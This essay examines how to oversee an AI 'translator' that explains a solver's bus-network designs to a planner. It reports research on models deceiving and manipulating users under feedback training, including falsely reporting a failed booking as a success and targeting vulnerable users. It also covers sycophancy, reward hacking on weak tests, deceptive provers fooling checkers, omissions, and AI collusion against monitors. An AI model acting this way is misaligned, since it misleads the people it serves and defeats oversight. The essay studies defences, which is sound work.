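Paid evaluators are strangers to the model, but a translator may come to know its users well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when its reward comes from its own users. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, and retrained it on the new ratings after each round of conversations.

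In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each user's background included hints about their character, but the result held even when the hints didn't describe them as gullible. The model scored the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Such tests are unlikely to include the few people the model treats differently.

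Another setting closely resembles the divided system. The model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

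A translator whose solver finds no bus network within the budget is in the same position. If the planner insists on a certificate, the translator can't claim success, because her checking program would find no valid proof. But it could still persuade her that the city doesn't need night buses, and no program would check that claim.

Real users may behave differently from the simulated ones in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. But they repeated the main result with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. The original model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the settings, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent it.

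Williams and colleagues expect anonymous annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model with no information about who will rate it can use only tricks that work on people in general. A developer could therefore train a translator on annotators' ratings and exclude its users' reactions. But the translator would then learn less about what a particular planner means by "a long wait", because it learns this partly from how she reacts to its work.

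### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

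OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about them than many accounts suggest.

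OpenAI's tests before the release failed to catch the sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. The small number of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these results and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

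The user trial was very unlikely to expose the problem, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward had trained the model to improve. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned about this kind of audit. A developer would make the same mistake by training a translator on planners' approval and then asking other planners whether they like its explanations.

The release began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because so many people were using the model and the change was obvious. A model that flattered only 2% of its users would have been much harder to notice.

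### Where sycophancy comes from

People like sycophantic models even when the effects are bad. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or one that wasn't. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. Models seem to acquire much of their sycophancy before approval training, although these preferences make that training a plausible cause.

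Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The table gives averages over the three families, calculated from the paper's figures. In the second test, the model chooses between two positions, so random choices would agree with the user about half the time.

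| Sycophantic behaviour | Text prediction | Example answers | Preferred answers | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The large increases in sycophancy came when models were trained on example answers, before the training on preferred answers that most researchers had blamed. That later training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A developer could therefore leave it out and still have a translator that learned from the examples to agree too readily.

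*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that such scores often combine. The first is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". All the base models in the study, which had learned only to predict text, already did this, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is giving up an answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers after a plain objection, while every model with further training gave them up more often.

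This last finding conflicts with the first row of the table, where the base models gave up more correct answers than their successors did. The methods may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a series of objections, some with reasons and citations, and had another model judge the replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and multiple-choice questions. The origin of this behaviour is still unsettled.

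Yao and colleagues also show why a lower score needn't mean that a model defers less. They measure how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the suggested one:

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

Suppose a translator gives a probability of 80% to "the district lost its night bus" and 10% to "it kept its night bus". The first answer's lead, measured as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the planner says that the district surely kept its bus, and her remark lowers the lead by 3, the translator changes its answer. Further training might raise the probability of the first answer to 96% and lower the second to 1%, for a lead of about 4.6. The same remark would still lower the lead by 3 but would no longer change the answer, so the developer would record less sycophancy even though the translator is as easily influenced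 as before. However, when the user's objection named another answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

Approval training can still amplify a tendency that is already there. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of a translator's explanations that hide a lost night bus before approval training, r the reward for an explanation, and β the strength with which training pursues the reward. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each explanation by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The share that hide the loss then changes by

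p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the explanations that hide the loss, m₀ is the average among those that disclose it, and Z is the average over all of them.

In an invented example, the strength of training, β, determines whether explanations that hide a loss become more or less common. An explanation that discloses the loss always receives a reward of 0.5. One that hides it usually receives nothing, but one in twenty is so charming that it receives 3. Hiding averages only 0.15, so a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect training to reduce it. If 20% of the explanations hide the loss at first, gentle training with β = 0.5 lowers the share to about 19%. Stronger training with β = 2 raises it to 66%, because it greatly increases the share of the few charming explanations.

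The formula also implies that the earlier stages matter, because training on preferences has little to amplify when p is close to zero. But by Yang and colleagues' measures, models are already highly sycophantic when that training begins.

These studies do not clearly show that newer training methods reliably reduce sycophancy. SmolLM3 got better at resisting objections at every stage, but OLMo 3 got worse after it had learned from example answers. The models in all three families have at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

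### How persuasive a translator could be

Training shapes a translator's incentive to mislead, but its ability to do so is separate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this ability directly by instructing language models to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations.

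The models moved people's ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, though they had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes. After eight hours of coaching with the model that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. No human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the models' average. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

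The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over the debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

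In the divided design, a translator can therefore be weak at mathematics and still very good at persuading people. The earlier calculation with invented numbers assumed that the translator had a fifth of the single system's ability to mislead because it was weaker. But the ability that matters there is persuasion, and a general language model keeps that when a developer hands the difficult mathematics to a separate solver. A developer who relies on the translator's weakness has to measure how well it persuades, because she can infer very little about that from a low score in mathematics.

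Keeping a translator from learning about its particular user may not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail in a model's messages affected their persuasiveness more than personalisation or model size did. However, another study found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were considerably more persuasive, so the evidence on personalisation is mixed.

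Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is some comfort in politics, where people have time to reconsider before they vote. But a planner may approve a bus network the same afternoon she reads the explanation, and the network will still be running long after she has changed her mind.

The models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of prior knowledge, compared with 7.0 at the 25th). A planner knows her city and can ask an engineer, so she may be harder to mislead. But the translator's explanation may be her only source of information about the solver's work, whereas a voter can find many other arguments about public policy.

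### When a helpful assistant withholds information

A translator may leave something out even if its training gave it no reason to mislead. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps. Each sees only part of the situation, and only the person knows what she wants. By their definition, the assistant interferes with her observations if it could have given her more information without changing anything else.

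Free information never makes the expected result worse for someone deciding alone, according to a classic theorem. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant can still have good reason to withhold it. In one example, a person has to choose a version of a software package from a list. The assistant knows which versions will work on her computer but can't tell her, so the best it can do is remove the others from the list. They also prove that the assistant no longer has this reason if it can send her any message, though they point out that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

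An assistant can also withhold information to find out what somebody wants. A translator might show a planner an invented choice between short waits and wide coverage to learn how she weighs the two. This reason also disappears if she can communicate her preferences freely and both sides act optimally.

The third reason is that people make mistakes, and free communication doesn't remove it. Suppose one of two bus networks is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells the planner which is better, and a full report also tells her by how much. In Emmons and colleagues' model of human error, she picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in value as she sees it. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4, and the average result is

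4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93.

With the full report, she faces a difference of 1 half the time and of 7 the other half, so the average is

½(1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) ≈ 3.86.

She does slightly better with less information, because the full report makes her careless when the difference is small. Whether real planners make this mistake is an empirical question.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word deception for this behaviour. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even though she is less certain than she could be. If the planner knows that the translator mentions every change that affects more than fifty passengers a day, she can infer from its silence about a district that no change there affects that many. If she doesn't know the policy, she may take silence to mean that nothing changed.

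Omissions are therefore ambiguous evidence. An overseer who finds that a translator left the lost night bus out of its summary can't conclude that it meant to mislead the planner, since a translator that shared her goals might have done the same. This ambiguity helps a manipulative translator, which could always claim that it kept the summary short for her sake.

### What a partial check changes

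Where a program can check the translator's statements, as it can with the night buses, training can use the program's results instead of the planner's judgements, and much of the evidence from approval training no longer applies. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a proof checker or a set of program tests determines the reward, the reward will favour agreement over correctness only if somebody has specified the check badly.

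A check that covers too little can still produce misleading results. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the language model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34, with no reward model imitating human taste. It became better at convincing evaluators, who also relied on a few simple tests, but hardly any better at writing correct programs. The cut-off problems may have exaggerated the effect, but the result is expected when a reward covers only the easiest part of the job.

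Rewards for verifiable answers don't necessarily improve behaviour on other questions either. The final stage of training for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used such rewards. OLMo 3 sided with the user on matters of opinion 81.8% of the time before this stage and 93.5% afterwards, and four of the other five scores for the two models also rose, though by much less. Yang and colleagues didn't test why. A translator that has learned to be right about timetables may still tell the planner what she wants to hear about whether the timetable suits her city.

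Omissions are the hardest to deal with because a check for false sentences doesn't catch them. Suppose training deducts one point for each false sentence, and planners' approval falls by 0.3 points when an explanation mentions the lost night bus. The translator learns not to lie about the bus, because a lie would avoid the 0.3-point loss but incur a one-point deduction. It can still avoid the loss without any deduction by leaving the bus out. To change this, the developer has to deduct more than 0.3 points for the omission, which requires a list of the facts that every explanation must include.

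Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest keeping explanations short, since the models lost their advantage over debaters when they were limited to fewer claims. But a translator with only fifty words has to leave out almost everything, and the planner can't tell which omissions were for her benefit. She would be safer if a fixed program first listed every district that loses a service, and the translator then added its fifty words.

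## Training and checking a translator without rewarding approval

Rewarding a translator for a planner's approval is risky because the translator can win it by hiding the loss of a night bus service. But a translator could learn to predict her approval without being rewarded for causing it. Developers can try to arrange this by changing what training rewards, or by testing the translator's work against something other than her opinion.

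### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain its observations instead of acting on the world or trying to please anyone. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the work, now develops the system at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Much of its data would be things people wrote, and it would have to explain why they wrote them, so it is far from human-blind. That makes it a candidate for the translator's job in the divided design, not the solver's.

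One component, the world model, generates theories about causes and effects that could explain the data. It weighs each theory by Bayes' rule:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable unless it fits the data better. The other component, the inference machine, takes a question and some context and estimates the probability of an answer, averaging over the theories. For example, a planner could supply a timetable and ask how likely it is that somebody in the northern district will wait more than an hour after midnight. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist from one to the next.

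The system would treat most human text as a record of what somebody said. Suppose a consultant writes that the night service has improved everywhere. The training data would contain the fact that she wrote this, and the system would have to estimate whether it is true. If the claim starts at even odds, and she would write it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false (the bus company pays her), the probability that it is true rises only to

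0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

An ordinary language model learns from the same report that consultants write such sentences, and it may write one itself. Scientist AI would need to model the consultant and her interests to reach 60%, but it would use that model to discount her claim.

The system's training objective measures how far its probabilities are from those implied by its prior assumptions and a fixed set of data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule called consequence invariance, under which training may not reward, rank or select a version of the system because of what its answers bring about. Approval training breaks this rule, since a planner's approval is a consequence of the answer she reads. But the system can still learn about approval under this rule. If she gives an explanation a thumbs-down,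 developers may add the rating to the data for a later training run as another event to explain. The system could become very good at predicting her ratings without being rewarded for better ones. The developers would also have to avoid training five versions and keeping the one customers like best, because that would again make approval a reward.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

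P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose we group all possible systems, before training, by how well they meet the objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, so the assurance depends on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider, such as escaping human oversight, would take many wrong answers that fit together. The bound gives little assurance against an ordinary misleading explanation, because a single wrong answer is enough to hide the loss of a night bus. The argument about incentives still applies to such explanations.

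"True" might also not keep its meaning in training. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the system has to consider that they may have made it because it is true. But developers can't give feedback on hidden facts, which is the limit behind Friedl and colleagues' theorem. A variable labelled "the night service improved" might therefore come to mean "a well-informed person would say that the night service improved", which would explain most written reports equally well. Bengio and colleagues reply that the variable also has to fit measurements, translations and contradictions, and that a wrong meaning would fit them less simply. They treat this as a premise to test, and they concede that a network could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Records of when buses actually arrived would help to separate the two meanings, but many subjects have no such records.

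Little of the system seems to exist yet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a plan to begin with a safety filter fine-tuned from an existing language model and train the full system from scratch later. By then, researchers had tried the proposed inference methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions. The 2026 paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data but no finished algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. Be Giant's late-2026 feature *How to keep AI in check?* still describes the system as under construction. LawZero doesn't appear to have published tests of a complete Scientist AI, so the case for it rests on argument.

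### Choosing what to tell a particular reader

A probability does not explain a bus network, but Scientist AI also has an Explainer, which proposes statements that help to predict the answer. Users could ask for more detail about any of these statements. But a statement that helps the system to predict may mean nothing to the planner. If there are a hundred true sentences about the network and she will read fourteen, somebody has to choose them. Choosing well requires a model of her, because it depends on what she already knows and what she will infer from what is left out.

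Bengio and colleagues' general reply is that a system can model people without being an agent itself. That seems right, but something still has to turn its predictions into a choice of sentences. Suppose the system makes these invented predictions about two explanations:

| Explanation | Chance that she approves the network | Chance that she knows which district lost its bus |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with a chart of average waits | 90% | 15% |
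| Begins with the lost night bus | 55% | 90% |

The same human model supplies all four numbers. A program that maximises approval will choose the chart, and one that maximises her knowledge will choose the lost bus. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes this choice. It is ordinary code around the predictor and follows explicit, audited criteria. An engineer can read that code to see which column it maximises, but can't do the same with a network trained on approval, because its weights mix the prediction and the choice.

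A program that maximises the planner's knowledge needs a list of what the planner ought to know, and it may leave out anything not on the list. The predictor would also be just as useful to a manipulator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that users could use Scientist AI to write tailored propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. A predictor that predicts people better lets a scaffold with the wrong criterion do more harm.

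The proposed defence is a guardrail that predicts what would happen if the system released an answer. The designers define a harmful event H, and the system withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people set. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system puts the chance that they would at 55%, but it also predicts a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it gives no answer.

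For the bus network, H could be the event that the planner approves a design she would reject if she understood it. If the chance of this is 30% with the explanation and 5% without it, the difference in log-odds is about 2.1, and a threshold of 1 would block the explanation. This test is the closest the design comes to a direct reply to the objection about listeners. It requires an even better model of the planner, but uses the model only to veto explanations.

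Many small effects could still get past the guardrail. Twenty paragraphs that each add 0.1 to the logit would all pass a threshold of 1, but together they would raise the chance of a mistaken approval from 5% to 28%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem but don't settle how to divide a total allowance among many answers. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it may not be for a city whose old bus contract is about to expire.

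An honest system may also have to choose between several accurate predictions. Suppose the planner asks whether a new night route will survive its first year. If the system answers 20%, the bus company stops advertising the route, and its chance of surviving is 20%. If the system answers 80%, the company advertises, and the chance is 80%. Either forecast is accurate once she has read it, but they lead to different outcomes for the city. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold make this choice too, so that it follows a published rule instead of a preference hidden in the network.

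### Training a writer against a checker

Developers can also reward a translator for explanations that a separate model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the checker, learned to predict from a written solution whether the answer was correct. They rewarded one writer for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a deceptive writer for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the checker on the writers' new solutions and repeated the cycle.

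As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful writer's solutions more accurately, although nobody had rewarded the writer for pleasing them. They judged the deceptive writer's solutions less accurately, so a writer can learn to fool people by practising on a small model. The helpful writer also gave fewer correct answers than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The divided design might avoid this loss if developers first trained the solver for correct answers, then fixed its weights and trained only the translator against a checker.

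For the bus network, the checker could read an explanation and answer questions about the timetable, such as whether the northern district still has a night bus. A program would supply the correct answers. This setup could catch some of the omissions that a penalty for false sentences misses. If that penalty stops the deceptive writer from lying about the bus, the writer can only leave the bus out. The helpful writer, which is rewarded when the checker answers correctly, would learn to report both lost and surviving services. The checker would then learn to treat the omission of a district as a warning.

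But this works only if the writer has room to report everything that matters. Otherwise even the helpful writer has to leave things out, and readers can no longer learn anything from an omission. The questions must also be ones a program can answer, which rules out asking whether the network suits the city.

Long arguments are harder to check than school mathematics. A dishonest writer can hide an error among hundreds of steps, so that an honest opponent would need an impractical amount of computation to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which, under certain stability assumptions, an honest AI can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that a planner who follows such a debate would reach the right conclusion.

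### Translating the problem back

Prover–verifier training improves explanations, but the translator may already have written the wrong formal problem. In a round-trip check, an independent model receives only the formal problem and translates it back into plain words, which the planner or another program compares with the original request. In the timber merchant's case, the faulty formal problem had divided the storage capacity by 10,000. The new description would mention a warehouse that holds 20 units, and the merchant would probably notice.

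The check works less well when both models make the same mistake. Two language models trained on similar text may both treat "short waits" as meaning a short average wait. The second model may also leave out a detail that the first got wrong, for example by describing a formula as "the average wait" when it counts only the passengers whom buses serve. If the code calls a quantity "access for everyone", the second model may repeat the label without checking what the formula does. A program can strip out such labels before the second model reads the code, but the two models may still tend to make the same mistakes.

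In an invented example, the translator gets 10% of problems wrong. If the second model misses one error in ten, independently of what caused it, 1% of problems remain wrong after the check. But if 60% of the errors come from habits that both models share, and the check always misses those, the share that remains wrong is

0.10 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 6.4%.

If three models of the same kind miss the other errors independently, the figure only falls to about 6.0%. A second model with a different training history would be better, though developers can't easily measure how independent two models are.

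Some errors remain even when the translation back is perfect. The problem that minimised the average journey time to hospital would come back as "minimise the average journey time to hospital", and a planner who wanted everyone to arrive quickly might read that and agree. Translating back also doesn't test the data, since both models can correctly describe an outdated table of trips as a table of trips.

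Showing the planner what the problem permits may be more useful than describing it again. A program could search for the least attractive network that still scores well and show her, for example, that it would leave one district with a two-hour journey to hospital. She could object to that without understanding averages. The search will find only the kinds of harm it has been programmed to look for, so people would still need to review the specification.

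Developers should also be careful about rewarding the translator for passing the round trip. The reward would then depend on the second model's description, so the translator could learn to write problems that merely sound right when that model describes them.

### Reading the translator's picture of its user

If a translator has to model its reader, its overseers can at least try to see the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found that an open language model's internal state contained readable information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on that internal state. In its simplest form a probe computes

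score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal state at some point, and w and b are weights learned from conversations with known users. Chen and colleagues displayed the results beside the chat and let users change them, which also changed the model's answers. People who tried the dashboard liked seeing this information, and it helped them to notice biased answers.

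Later work suggests that users can't always correct a model's inferences about them by talking to it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that language models inferred demographic traits from stereotypical hints in a conversation. For some groups, the inferences persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. The researchers could correct these inferences by using a probe to change the model's internal state.

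Neither study tested for manipulation, and a probe alone probably couldn't detect it. A score for "skims the pages about the suburbs" would be high in both an honest translator and a manipulative one, which is why Garrabrant thought overseers could not tell the two apart. But engineers can change the picture as well as read it, so they can test what the translator does with it.

Suppose engineers deliberately remove a suburb's night bus from a network and have the translator explain the network twice, once using its picture of the reader and once using a picture of an average reader. They show the explanations to many planners who skim the parts about suburbs. If 85% of these planners learn about the lost bus from the first explanation and 70% from the second, the translator is using its picture to inform them. If only 40% learn about it from the first explanation, and more planners approve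 the network after reading that explanation than after reading the second, the translator is using its picture against them. The test measures the effect on readers, so nobody has to decide what the translator intended.

This test covers only the flaws that the engineers planted and the traits that they thought to change. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A dashboard of age, gender and education might have shown nothing unusual about them. The researchers knew who these users were and could have trained a probe to find them, but a company with real users has no such list. Changing one trait may also affect others that the model stores in a similar way, which would make a change in the explanation hard to interpret.

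## Drexler's open agency model and the division of roles

When a planner relies on a single translator, the same system writes the formal problem and explains the solution, so nobody else can report its mistakes. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the engineer Eric Drexler argued for dividing this kind of work among many systems. He contrasts his model with the unitary agent of much writing on AI risk, a single system that has its own goals, makes plans, perhaps secretly, and acts on them. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Generative models propose a variety of plans, most of which are never carried out, and other systems criticise and compare them. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems report on the results so that people can revise the plan.

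In Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, competing AI systems advise people about problems and options, and people choose the plan. He thinks the model fits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where planning, execution and auditing are naturally separate jobs. It fits driving poorly, because a driver has to decide quickly. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares it to organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person in them understands everything.

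### The bus network in six roles

Suppose the planner asks an open agency for buses that get people to work and to the hospital without long waits. The table lists predicting effects separately from criticism because predicting effects requires a different model of people.

| Role | Work on the bus network | Need for a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Read the request and design several networks | Yes, of the planner, to interpret "long waits" |
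| Criticise | Look for flaws in the networks and in the arguments for them | No, to count the buses; yes, to recognise an argument that would mislead her |
| Predict effects | Simulate journeys on each network | Yes, of passengers, though a crude one may do |
| Advise | Compare the networks and explain them to the planner, who chooses | Yes, a detailed one of the planner |
| Carry out | Order buses, publish timetables, agree shifts with the drivers | Only to deal with people, such as the drivers |
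| Monitor | Measure the waits and report on them | No, to measure; yes, to report |

Every role in an open agency has to model people for at least part of its work, whereas in the divided design only the translator has to model the planner. Spreading the work across roles therefore increases the number of components that model people. Each model could be smaller than the translator's, since a forecaster can use passenger models as simple as Bloomington's, and a sensor at a bus stop doesn't have to model the planner's beliefs.

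But the open agency model doesn't require the models of people to be small. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. He has also suggested that two similar roles may need only different prompts. If one large language model fills all six roles, it has the same information about people when it designs the routes as when it explains them, and the agency has no human-blind component. A developer could still combine the two designs by using a human-blind solver to propose the routes, but somebody would then have to formalise the request for the solver.

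Dividing the roles does weaken each system's influence over the planner. The system that explains a network to her did not design it. If the designer conceals the loss of a night bus, a critic can tell her about it, and if every critic misses it, a monitor may find people waiting for that bus once the network is running. In terms of the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, each system may be as able to mislead her as before, but it is less likely to escape detection.

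This advantage may not last if developers retrain the proposers on the networks that planners pick, because approval then becomes the reward again. Drexler sensibly considers poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection, but this rule also favours a proposer that explains a bad plan well. He acknowledges elsewhere that people will keep and spread whichever systems give them appealing results, even if the systems have no such intention.

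### Making collusion fragile

Critics and monitors protect the planner only if they don't collude with the systems they are supposed to check. Some researchers expect very capable AI systems to collude whatever their designers do. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can prevent this. He treats each component as an actor that might deceive people if it could, and asks which arrangements would make collusion likely to fail. The first two columns of the table give his conditions, and the third applies them to translators that work on the planner's request.

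| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | For the translators |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Twenty translators instead of two |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it | A single objection starts an inquiry |
| Similar actors | Diverse actors, for example with different histories or adversarial objectives | Models from different developers, some of them rewarded for finding what others left out |
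| Free communication | Communication through limited channels | No translator sees another's draft |
| Repeated decisions and observable actions | Single-move decisions and limited observability | Fixed weights and no record of earlier requests |
| Common knowledge of the circumstances | No shared knowledge of them | No translator knows how many others there are |

The condition about single-move decisions comes from elementary game theory. If two translators work together every week and can see what the other did, and one exposes the other today, the other may punish it next week, so both can learn to stay silent. A translator that handles each request as if it were the only one can neither reward silence nor punish exposure. Drexler calls such decisions "history-blind". He points out that developers have ordinary reasons to want most of these conditions anyway. For example, competing proposals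 tend to improve quality, and a fixed model gives more stable results than one that keeps changing.

The planner also has to decide how to combine the translators' reports. In an invented example, five translators each have a 30% chance of exposing a concealed loss, independently of one another. If one objection is enough to start an inquiry, the loss stays hidden only when all five keep silent, which happens in

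0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

of cases. With twenty translators the figure is below 0.1%. But if the planner goes by the majority, the loss stays hidden whenever at least three of the five are silent, which happens in about 84% of cases. She would do better with a single translator, whose silence would hide the loss in 70%.

The difference between these rules also helps explain an apparent counterexample to Drexler's argument. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. A coup doesn't need everyone's support, so it meets Drexler's condition that partial collusion is enough. Adding actors does much more to prevent collusion when one defector can ruin the plan.

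Acting on every objection, however, means investigating more false alarms. If each translator also raises a false alarm about 5% of sound networks, five translators together will flag about 23% of sound networks, and twenty will flag 64%. A planner who has investigated a dozen false alarms may stop reading the objections.

The usual reply to Drexler is that twenty systems far more intelligent than people will find a way to cooperate if they would all gain by it. They might not even need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Copies of one model are especially worrying because each copy can work out what the others will decide by making its own decision. In the invented example, if all the translators decide alike, the loss stays hidden in 70% of cases, however many translators the planner consults.

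Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't is no refutation. He adds that a very intelligent system would recognise when it was surrounded by rivals and critics unlike itself, and see that conspiring was risky. This seems a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that a particular set of translators is diverse enough. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, finds Drexler's argument convincing but thinks it requires careful design and large groups. He expects the probability of collusion between only two unconstrained systems to approach 1 as they become more capable.

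A design with one translator and one solver has the fewest possible actors, so it has to rely on the other conditions. It does well on diversity if the solver has never seen human text, and on communication if only formal problems pass between the two. It loses both advantages if a developer uses two copies of a general language model, as developers might, judging by many current mathematical systems.

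### Several translators for one request

Independently trained translators can check one another without the planner having to read a formal problem. Suppose she asks for a network that gets everybody to the hospital quickly. One translator writes a problem that minimises the average journey, and another writes one that minimises the longest journey. The solver works on both. A small program then measures each network by both standards and might report the following invented figures:

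| Network | Average journey to hospital | Longest journey to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the first translator's problem | 24 minutes | 120 minutes |
| From the second translator's problem | 31 minutes | 55 minutes |

The planner can now see that her request had two meanings and decide which one she intended. A single translator would have chosen for her, possibly without telling her. This check doesn't depend on either translator being honest about its own work, because the program calculates the figures from the routes.

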